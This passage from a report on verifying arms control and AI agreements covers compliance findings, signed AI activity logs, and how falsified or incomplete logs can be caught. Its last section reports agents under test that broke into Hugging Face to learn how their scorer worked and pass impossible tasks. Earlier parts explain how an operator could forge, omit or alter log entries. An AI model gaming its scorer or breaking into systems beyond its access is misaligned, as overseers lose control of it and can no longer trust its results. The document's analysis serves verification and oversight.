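| Russia | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Held small nuclear tests without notice, according to earlier editions | Concern |
| China and Russia | Voluntary halts to nuclear testing | Are not open about work at their test sites | Adherence concern |

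The department gives neither a probability nor a legal standard for these grades. "Reason to believe" resembles the standard of reasonable grounds, but "has determined" might mean 60% sure or 99% sure. American intelligence agencies attach likelihoods and confidence levels to their judgments, but those scales don't specify how likely a breach must be before the department calls it a violation.

The word "concern" also doesn't distinguish doubt about what a state did from doubt about what the agreement forbids. Suppose officials are 95% sure that a state set off a tiny nuclear explosion, but only 50% sure that the agreement forbids one so small. In another case, they are 50% sure that a state made a weapon and 95% sure that the agreement bans it. If the two doubts are independent, the chance of a violation is about 48% in each case, and both would be compliance concerns. Negotiators could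 resolve the first by clarifying the text, while the second would need inspectors.

Burma shows how long a concern can last. The department wrote in 2025 that the evidence "does not support a conclusion" that Burma had broken the NPT during the previous year. It had no new conduct or analysis to report, but said it was still concerned about Burma's lack of openness regarding past nuclear work and referred readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details. Those editions came out soon after a defecting army officer described secret nuclear work under the military government.

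This finding leaves Burma under suspicion without declaring a violation, and the law keeps the question open until somebody resolves it. The department suggests that Burma do so by accepting an additional protocol with the IAEA. An accused state is therefore not found in violation when evidence is lacking, but it has to act to remove the suspicion. That seems reasonable as a way of keeping track of old questions, but it would be unfair for another government to treat a ten-year-old concern as though evidence had been accumulating for ten years.

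### From "likely violation" to "concern"

Cold War officials stated their uncertainty in the findings themselves. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet non-compliance that graded seven accusations. The report called some of them violations without qualification. It called a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia "almost certainly" a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. It called Soviet underground nuclear tests a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

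A year later Washington dropped the "almost" from its verdict on the radar, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The other hedged verdict, on the nuclear tests, looked weaker with time. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the strength of its shock waves. The rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs more of their energy than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so applying the Nevada formula to Soviet tests would overestimate their yield. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported that statistical studies of the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

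When the department graded a verdict "likely", readers could expect some of those verdicts to be wrong. The modern grades have no middle step like this, so the department now expresses its uncertainty in its statements of fact. In August 2019, for example, it wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" but graded the finding only as a concern. Outside analysts compare successive editions closely because such changes in wording can signal a change of policy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) lists passages that were new that year.

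### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In July 2014 the State Department announced that it had determined Russia to be "in violation of its obligations under the INF Treaty" by possessing, producing or flight-testing a cruise missile in that range. It did not name the missile or describe any tests.

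Russia denied the charge and said that the Americans had not explained which missile they meant. American officials replied that they had privately given Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, for instance by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that it claimed could also fire cruise missiles. Inspectors could not settle the matter because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

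The public learned the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, only in late 2017. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, described the reasoning. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 km. Each set of tests could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

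The argument depends on both sets of tests having used the same missile, and Coats did not publish the evidence for that. Russia answered that the 9M729 could fly no farther than 480 km. In January 2019, Russia showed a launcher and a missile canister to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. American officials stayed away and rightly objected that nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its container.

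By then, other governments supported the charge. The Dutch government had told its parliament in November 2018 that Dutch intelligence confirmed the missile's existence and range, and in December NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation. In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August.

Further evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. A military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If that is right, Russia's claim of a 480 km limit was almost certainly false. The report makes Russia's account much harder to believe, but it doesn't quite prove the 2014 finding, because Russia could have modified the missile in the six years after the treaty ended.

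### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020. He added that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT equivalent. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

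The charge differed from the compliance reports. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* says the 2020 edition noted that China had blocked access to its seismic sensors, and referred readers with clearance to highly classified intelligence. The 2025 edition identified no new testing issues, at least in its public part, and The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that it did not mention any such Chinese test.

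Eleven days after the speech, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw presented the American evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

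The test-ban organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors although the treaty is not yet in force. On the day of the accusation, its head said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart (Floyd, 2026). The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far below that, so their cause could not be assessed with confidence from its data alone. The first statement therefore did not rule out a test that small, although it sounded like an acquittal.

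NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, also found a small signal from the area. The signal's compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock, were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake it sideways. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but earthquakes can show it too, particularly when only one good station recorded them. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

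Even if an explosion certainly took place, it may not have been nuclear. Chemical and nuclear blasts of the same size produce very similar seismic waves, and governments set off chemical charges underground. In September 2026 the United States exploded one to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)).

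*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from SWP, a German research institute that advises the government, makes a more detailed case for the accusation. DiNanno alleged that China had muffled its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavern so that less of its energy reaches the rock. SWP estimates that decoupling reduces the apparent yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40, so the State Department's figure of 10 tons would imply a true yield of at least 200 to 400 tons. SWP considers that too large for the chemical explosions used in legal weapons experiments. It also suggests that the second signal came from the cavern collapsing.

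The yield argument is partly circular. The explosion had a true yield of hundreds of tons only if somebody muffled it, and the main reason to think somebody did is the suspicion that it was a nuclear test. Without a cavern to muffle it, the estimated yield is 10 tons, which chemical explosives could easily supply. A collapsing cavern would be in the same place as the explosion, but Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 km apart. This doesn't rule out the collapse theory, since estimated positions for such faint events can be wrong by tens of kilometres.

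SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive, but it also counts China's conduct against China. China has offered no convincing alternative explanation, and it declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. This is an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it controls. The inference is weak here because China is secretive about its nuclear forces in general and might behave the same way if it had nothing to hide about June 2020.

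China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The suspicion has some basis, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. According to SWP, the American moratorium has a clause that permits a return to testing if another state tests. The United States therefore had an interest in accusing China, though the accusation may still be true.

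The legal position is uncertain too. China has signed the test-ban treaty but not ratified it, and a signatory's main duty is to avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose. Under the State Department's own definitions, a test might count as a violation of that duty or as non-adherence to a voluntary moratorium. A 2026 edition would have had to choose between these findings, and it would have needed the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, which the law does not require for a speech.

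*The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, October 2026) observed that nobody had independently confirmed the charge. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and nine states whose ratification is required have yet to ratify it. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites in the meantime. Washington seems to be moving in that direction. It has held quiet talks with Beijing about China's arsenal and the suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). It has also been pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (KOAA, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, 2026). Visits would help more with future suspicions than with an event six years ago.

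### Accusing on secret evidence

Critics fault the compliance reports for opposite reasons. Some think the reports accuse countries too freely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the department in 2020 for blaming other countries and offering little evidence, at a time when the Trump administration was itself abandoning arms control agreements.

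Others think the reports are too cautious and too vague to act on. A "concern" lets officials record a suspicion without deciding what to do about it. Congress has repeatedly tried to force clearer answers. In 1999 it required the department to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, publicly where practicable. In December 2014, five months after the verdict on the Russian missile, it told the Secretary of Defense to alert the President to any significant suspected breach missing from the latest report. Once the President refers the matter to the State Department, it has 60 days to send Congress an assessment. DiNanno (2026) expressed the same impatience in testimony to the Senate in March, arguing that "we are only pursuing the illusion of security" without verification, enforcement and the will to deal with non-compliance.

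Defenders of secrecy reply that publishing the evidence would reveal how the United States obtained it. The coordinates of a missile test, for example, could show Russia which of its test ranges American sensors were watching, and Russia could then move the next test elsewhere. SWP accepts this argument in the Chinese case but adds that more information from the United States would allow a better assessment.

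The argument is sound, but an accuser with a weak case could make it just as easily, and outsiders can't tell a weak case from a strong one. Members of Congress with clearance can read the annexes, and allies can compare the claims with their own intelligence, as the Netherlands did. These checks are valuable, but nobody who carries them out is neutral. When the International Court of Justice weighs an official report, it considers who wrote it and whether the other side disputes the facts. On both counts, a State Department finding would carry little weight against a state that denied the charge, unless Washington also produced the evidence.

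Secrecy would be less of a problem for accusations based on signed AI activity logs, because the accused state would have supplied the evidence and the accuser would have no informant to protect. Evidence of an undeclared data centre would probably come from intelligence, so the accuser would again have to choose between exposing its sources and asking other governments to take its word.

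## What a signed log can prove: origin, integrity, completeness and truth

A signed log is an AI activity log whose entries carry cryptographic signatures and form a chain, so that later changes show. A state that hands one over could still have forged it, altered it, left things out of it or fed it false information. Anyone who relies on the log has to establish four separate claims:

- Origin: a particular device wrote the entry.
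- Integrity: nobody has changed the entry since.
- Completeness: nothing that ran is missing from the log.
- Truth: the entry describes what actually happened.

Cryptography can provide strong evidence of a log's origin and integrity, but much weaker evidence of its completeness and truth, which matter most when the log comes from the state under suspicion.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

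A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Most logging systems use SHA-256, which produces hashes of 64 characters. Nobody has published a way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from that entry and the hash of the entry before it. A toy example can use the imaginary chatbot company's log, with a fifth entry added in which the second agent reports a 30% saving. One number stands for each entry. The chain starts from 10, and each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's number and dividing by 97.

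| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash if the 3 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job reserving 8 chips | 8 | 78 | 78 |
| 2. Instruction to 1 new agent | 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 3. Search reading 3 optimizer files | 3 | 49 | 46 |
| 4. Code run of 41 minutes | 41 | 93 | 72 |
| 5. Report of a 30% saving | 30 | 2 | 49 |

Suppose the company changes the 3 to a 0 to hide that its agent read the optimizer files. If it leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who repeats the arithmetic gets 46 where the log has 49. If it corrects the third hash, the fourth no longer matches. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a logging system of this kind, in which a checking program can recompute the chain from the start and report the first break.

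The company can get round this by replacing every hash from the third onward. The log is then consistent again, but it ends in 49 instead of 2. Only an inspector who had already written down the 2 could tell. Deleting the fifth entry is even easier, because the first four still form a valid chain. The defence is anchoring, which means regularly giving the latest hash to someone the log-keeper doesn't control.

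The toy function is easy to cheat, because 100 files would give the same hash as 3. SHA-256 does not have this flaw, but an agreement meant to last for decades would need a procedure for replacing it if somebody found a weakness.

A Merkle tree lets an inspector check one entry without seeing the others. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To check the third of four entries, an inspector needs that entry, the hash of the fourth, the joint hash of the first two, and the root. With a million entries, the check takes about 20 hashes. A company could therefore show inspectors one disputed entry and keep the rest secret.

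### Origin: who holds the key

A device signs the hash of each log entry with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the signer had the private key, but it proves that a particular device wrote the entry only if the key never left that device.

In a data centre, the AI chips could sign the logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would issue signed certificates of the code and data behind each result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes similar "receipts" from special security processors. Inspectors would also need attestation, a signed statement from the hardware of which software it is running. Otherwise, a genuine chip running altered logging software could put genuine signatures on false entries.

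These schemes depend on a chip keeping its key secret from its owner, which is hard when the owner is a state with its own laboratories. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel and AMD security technologies during 2024. The chip's designer may even be a company in the accused country. A state that extracted the key could sign entries on any computer. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it could also fake a chip's location.

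How serious this weakness is depends on whom the entry helps. If an entry incriminates the state, the state can disown it only by claiming that somebody stole its key and forged the entry. That is possible, but the claim would be hard to maintain if the state had sent inspectors the matching hash the same day. For incriminating entries, origin could therefore meet the standard of conclusive proof. If the entry helps the state, inspectors have to consider that the state had both the motive and the means to extract the key. With present chips, they would have little reason to accept the entry's origin on more than the balance of probabilities.

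### Integrity: Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) is the most complete published test of these methods on agent logs. For each action, its program records what the agent proposed to do, which rules the system checked, whether a human approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent had used, the software versions and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because companies may regard that as a trade secret.

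The recorder chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then chains the roots and posts them on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Each root is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the entries. The recorder can encrypt each entry with its own key, so an operator can disclose three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

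Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions, including the last two. They edited, deleted and reordered entries, and created a second version of the log that split off from the first. The table shows how many of these attempts each level of protection detected.

| Protection | Edited | Deleted | Reordered | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
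| Hash chain only | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain, trees and outside anchoring | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. Only anchoring exposed the second version, because each version was internally consistent. There were no false alarms. The test covered only ten positions, but the results follow from the mathematics, so a larger test would probably give the same results.

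The protection also takes little computing time and storage. With it, recording an entry typically took 48 microseconds, and storage per entry rose from 272 to 512 bytes. At those rates, a data centre that logged a billion actions a day would need about 13 hours of one processor core's time and 512 gigabytes of storage each day, plus space for long prompts and outputs. These timings come mainly from artificial data, but 38 replayed actions by a real coding agent took less time per entry.

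Anchoring protects only the entries the operator has already anchored. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by AI models, uses the interval between anchors to measure how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. A state that sent its latest hash once a day could rewrite up to a day's entries, and sending it more often would shorten that window. Inspectors would also have to watch for late anchors.

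An arms control treaty would not need a blockchain, because the state could send its hashes to the inspectorate and to its rival. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain for parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, and say that cheaper methods may serve those who have. If only the state held the hashes, outsiders would still have to trust it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about companies with sole control of their logs.

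For entries already anchored with an outside party, integrity could meet the standard of conclusive proof, but that would not show that the entries are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues built the recorder for disputes in which the operator may want to alter past records, but they concede that it cannot guarantee the truth of entries written after an adversary takes full control of the computers. In a treaty dispute, the suspected state controls the computers from the first entry, so a log may be unaltered and still be false.

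### Why completeness is the hard claim

If the chatbot company had also run a sixth job and never logged it, the five entries and their hashes, signatures and anchors would be the same as if that job had never run. Zhao (2026) proves the general point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Two histories can produce the same log, one in which the operator complied and one in which it broke the rules and left the violation out. A test that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so if it answers "compliant", it will be wrong in the second. Signatures, chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the entries the operator chose to submit.

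The test therefore needs a record that the operator doesn't write. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail server, which other staff run, recorded four. The extra email shows that something is wrong, but not who sent it, because a person might have used the agent's account.

One reliable record of a forbidden action is enough to prove a breach, but proving compliance requires evidence that would have exposed any forbidden action. The IAEA has the same difficulty showing that a country has no secret nuclear plants.

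In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second record helps. They added a hash chain to a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and records what the agent did, and made the harness falsify its records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it omitted a reply from the AI model, and in the other half it invented a sentence. The hash chain passed its check every time.

Outside the harness, the researchers then kept a ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the AI model, and of every process the harness started and every file it changed. In a later test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing records with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. That result is consistent with an underlying false alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, but even at that rate an alarm would be about 27 times as likely for an altered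 record as for an unaltered one. In a similar test, a panel of human readers without the ledger flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones, so a flag from them was only about four times as likely for an altered record.

The ledger also showed that a widely used coding harness had dropped some of the model's replies from its records in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it. When the model sent several requests at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the requests nor the rejection. A missing entry therefore doesn't show that anyone meant to hide something.

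Dai and colleagues assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. They could check this assumption against the AI company's own copies of 708 exchanges, all of which matched. A treaty inspector would often have no outside copy, because the AI company would be running its own model in its own building, under the government that inspectors suspect. An independent record would then have to come from the inspectors' equipment or from the physical traces of computation.

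### Checking the log against the building

Computation uses chips and electricity and usually produces network traffic, all of which inspectors could measure. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to expose a violation on its own.

| Layer | What inspectors would compare with the log | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
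| Security features in chips | The chips' own signed records | The state may have designed or tampered with the chips | Some features exist; robust ones need years of work |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Power and other sensors | Total computation | Large margins of error | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff report | Small, loyal teams | Could start soon |
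| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Good liars | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Signs of undeclared work | Hard for other states to check | Already exists |

Inspectors would naturally begin by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start at once if governments let them into data centres, where they would also install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. The count sets an upper limit on the computation that the log has to cover. A site with 1,000 chips, for example, has 24,000 chip-hours available each day.

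Inspectors can then draw up a balance, much as the IAEA does for uranium. Suppose the logged jobs would take 10,000 chip-hours at the chips' theoretical top speed. If inspectors assume the chips run at 50% of that speed, the jobs should take 20,000 chip-hours. If meters show that the chips were busy for 24,000 chip-hours, 4,000 are missing from the log. But if the chips ran at only 42%, the jobs would take about 23,800 chip-hours and almost nothing would be missing. According to Baker and colleagues, real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the equipment, so an inefficient company could look like a cheat. The detailed pattern of a job's power use might help inspectors tell the two apart, but nobody has shown that a determined state couldn't imitate it.

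These methods suit large projects, and Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Research can be much smaller. The chatbot company's run used eight chips for 41 minutes, or about 5.5 chip-hours. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the site's capacity, the remaining 240 chip-hours a day would be enough for more than 40 such runs. Network taps might also miss them, because eight chips often sit in one server and need not send data outside it.

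In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that rules on computation in data centres were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort by governments. They thought governments could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new security features inside chips would take several years. Baker and colleagues were less optimistic about the outside devices because some of the analysis needed to interpret their data was still an unsolved problem. Devices that record network traffic may well therefore be ready long before anyone can reliably interpret the traffic.

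Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to protect secrets. Each data centre would send out only hashes of its code and data. When inspectors chose a job to examine, the state would load the original code and data into a neutral data centre that the parties had built together. Software there would check that the originals matched the hashes, test them against the rules and release only the result.

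If governments built such a system, it might provide clear and convincing evidence that no large training run was missing from the log, but it could not do the same for a small experiment. A clean balance would be almost equally likely whether or not the experiment took place, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and inspectors would learn almost nothing. However, a single well-documented job that doesn't appear in the log could prove conclusively that the log is incomplete.

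### Truth: can inspectors repeat the computation?

A log entry may be genuine, unaltered and still false. Dai and colleagues showed this by inserting a program that changed failed software tests into passes before either the AI model or the record received the result, so their ledger of the model's messages recorded the false passes. In all 11 runs where the program had a failed test to change, a separate record of how each process had ended exposed the change.

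For an ordinary computation, the most direct check is to repeat it. Inspectors would pick logged jobs at random, run the same code on the same data in a data centre they trusted, and compare the results. But AI chips round their numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that even an honestly reported computation may not match exactly when an auditor repeats it on different hardware, or on the same hardware with different scheduling.

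*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that inspectors need not accept approximate matches, whose tolerance a state might exploit to hide messages or extra computation. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, ran language models on several types of Nvidia chip and got results that were identical down to the last bit, provided that the chip type, software versions, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same between runs. The results also depended on how many requests a chip handled together, which the operator could log as one extra whole number for each pass through the model. An earlier method of making results independent of this number had slowed the chips by about 20%.

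Some compressed models use software that adds up partial results in whatever order they arrive, and these still gave different answers each time. Cankaya's program, which runs on an ordinary processor and predicts a chip's exact results, worked, but mostly on parts of one small model. One expert told Baker and colleagues that such emulation costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip. Cankaya also tested models that were answering prompts, whereas the disputed run at the chatbot company was a training run. Exact re-running therefore looks practical for much everyday use of AI, if operators are required to log the right settings, but not yet for every kind of research.

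Sampling works well against widespread falsification but poorly against rare falsification. If a state falsified 1% of its logged jobs and inspectors re-ran 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. If it falsified only two jobs in 100,000, the same sample would give them a chance of about 0.6%.

A match also has limits as evidence. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could submit "training" code that merely loads a finished model from the supposed data, or could log the same job several times to account for more chip-hours. Inspectors could catch some of this by examining the code and checking for duplicates. Some log entries, such as the job description "Cut the running cost of the customer-service model", are not computations, so nobody can re-run them to find out whether the stated purpose was the real one.

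Inspectors could treat a logged result as conclusively proved if they have repeated the job exactly. They would still need anchors and power readings to show that the job ran at the stated time. A job description is only the company's own account, but it could provide reasonable grounds for a finding if it agreed with other evidence.

### How American courts treat machine records

American federal courts treat the authenticity of a machine-produced record as a separate question from its accuracy. Since December 2017, rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a party authenticate data copied from a device with a certificate from a qualified person, who would normally confirm that the copy has the same hash as the original. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for records from an electronic system that "produces an accurate result".

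The certificates spare the party from bringing a technician to court, but no one has to believe the record, and the other side can still argue that it is wrong or misleading. To authenticate an item, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to conclude that it is what the party claims. A signed log would probably pass this test easily, and a court could then consider it, but that would not show that its entries are true.

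Hearsay rules generally stop a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that it is true. Purely automatic records usually fall outside these rules because no person made the statement. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* that map coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay, and left possible machine errors to the rules on authentication. An AI agent's log is a harder case, since the agent may write descriptions and explanations much as a person would. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed rule 707, which would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability test for expert witnesses.

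Dai and colleagues named their study after the hearsay rule because a harness's record is only the harness's own account of what happened. But American courts generally let a party use its opponent's own statements against it, though they generally don't let it offer its own out-of-court statements in its favour. It is sensible to treat a state's AI logs similarly, giving more weight to an entry that incriminates the state than to one that clears it, because states rarely invent evidence against themselves.

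### The Horizon convictions

The British Post Office scandal shows the danger of presuming that a computer record is true. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Faults in Horizon made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that its subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases involving Horizon data.

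Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Subpostmasters could rarely find such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the data and the records of known faults. Seema Misra, who ran the branch in West Byfleet, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of more than £74,000. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

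Fujitsu employees gave courts statements describing the controls that protected data stored in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, from alteration. Those controls could not correct an entry that was wrong from the start. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash pressed "Enter" several times on a frozen screen, and Horizon recorded £32,000. Each entry accurately recorded a key press, but £24,000 of the recorded cash did not exist.

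In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

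A treaty that presumed AI logs to be accurate could repeat this mistake, but the presumption would favor the accused. Horizon's operator used the records to accuse subpostmasters who could not examine the system. In an AI dispute, the accused state would run the system, hold the data and know about the faults, and the inspectors would be the ones unable to examine it.

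## From logged activity to a breach: purpose, presumptions and missing records

A genuine log is only the start of an accusation. To prove that a state broke an agreement restricting AI research, an accuser has to establish four claims:

1. The log is authentic.
2. The logged activity took place.
3. The activity was of a prohibited kind or had a prohibited purpose.
4. The state is answerable for it.

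Signatures can establish that a log is authentic, as long as the company promptly sent its hashes to an outside party. They partly support the claim that the activity took place, since a device signed a statement that it ran the job, but inspectors may need to repeat the job or check power readings to be sure. Signatures don't show why the work was done or whether the state is responsible for it.

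The accusation is right only if all four claims are true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the accuser is 99% sure that the log is authentic, 95% sure that the activity took place if the log is authentic, 60% sure that the purpose was forbidden, and 95% sure that the state is responsible for it. The chance that the accusation is right is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 54%. Perfect signatures would add less than one percentage point, while raising the 60% to 80% would bring the total to about 71%. An accuser with a well-signed log should therefore put most of the remaining effort into establishing the purpose.

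### Judging purpose by type and quantity

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem, because many poisons have ordinary uses. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are weapons unless they are meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

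The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors test a claimed purpose without having to establish anyone's intent. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. If an ink factory buys 200 tonnes a year and sells ink containing 20 tonnes, the state has to explain the other 180. For the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, the treaty also caps each country's total at one tonne, even for permitted purposes.

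Quantity is a poorer guide to the purpose of AI research. An army needs tonnes of a nerve agent, but a company can test an idea on eight chips and then use it in a training run of any size. The type of work is more informative. The imaginary chatbot company had asked its agents to cut the cost of running its customer-service model. That cost depends mainly on the model's size. A better optimizer reduces the cost of training, which the company may pay only once, so an accuser could argue that the experiment did nothing for the stated task.

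The company might answer that it retrains the chatbot every week, in which case cheaper training does save money. Inspectors could check the log for weekly training runs and look at what happened to the altered optimizer afterwards. The company's account would be much less convincing if somebody had passed the optimizer to the team that trains its largest models.

An agreement could instead ban a kind of work whatever its purpose, such as any change that reduces the computation needed for training. The log entry would then come close to proving the breach, but the ban would also stop a company from making its chatbot cheaper. Scher classes organisations as high-risk partly because their legitimate work resembles the forbidden research. Inspectors would therefore spend much of their time where logs of permitted and forbidden work look most alike.

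### What the agents' own reasoning can prove

Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, which might give an accuser more direct evidence of purpose. An incident in July 2026 shows how much such evidence can establish. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate why, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In six days on OpenAI's premises, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

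METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, which "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked their work. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks wanted the scorer to pass them anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that this was the most common reason the agents gave. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks, or obtain credentials and infrastructure that the group could share.

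The written reasoning mattered because the agents were acting on a false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the scorer would have accepted the answers the agents already had. An outsider would have seen very little motive for the attack, and might have dismissed the true explanation as implausible.

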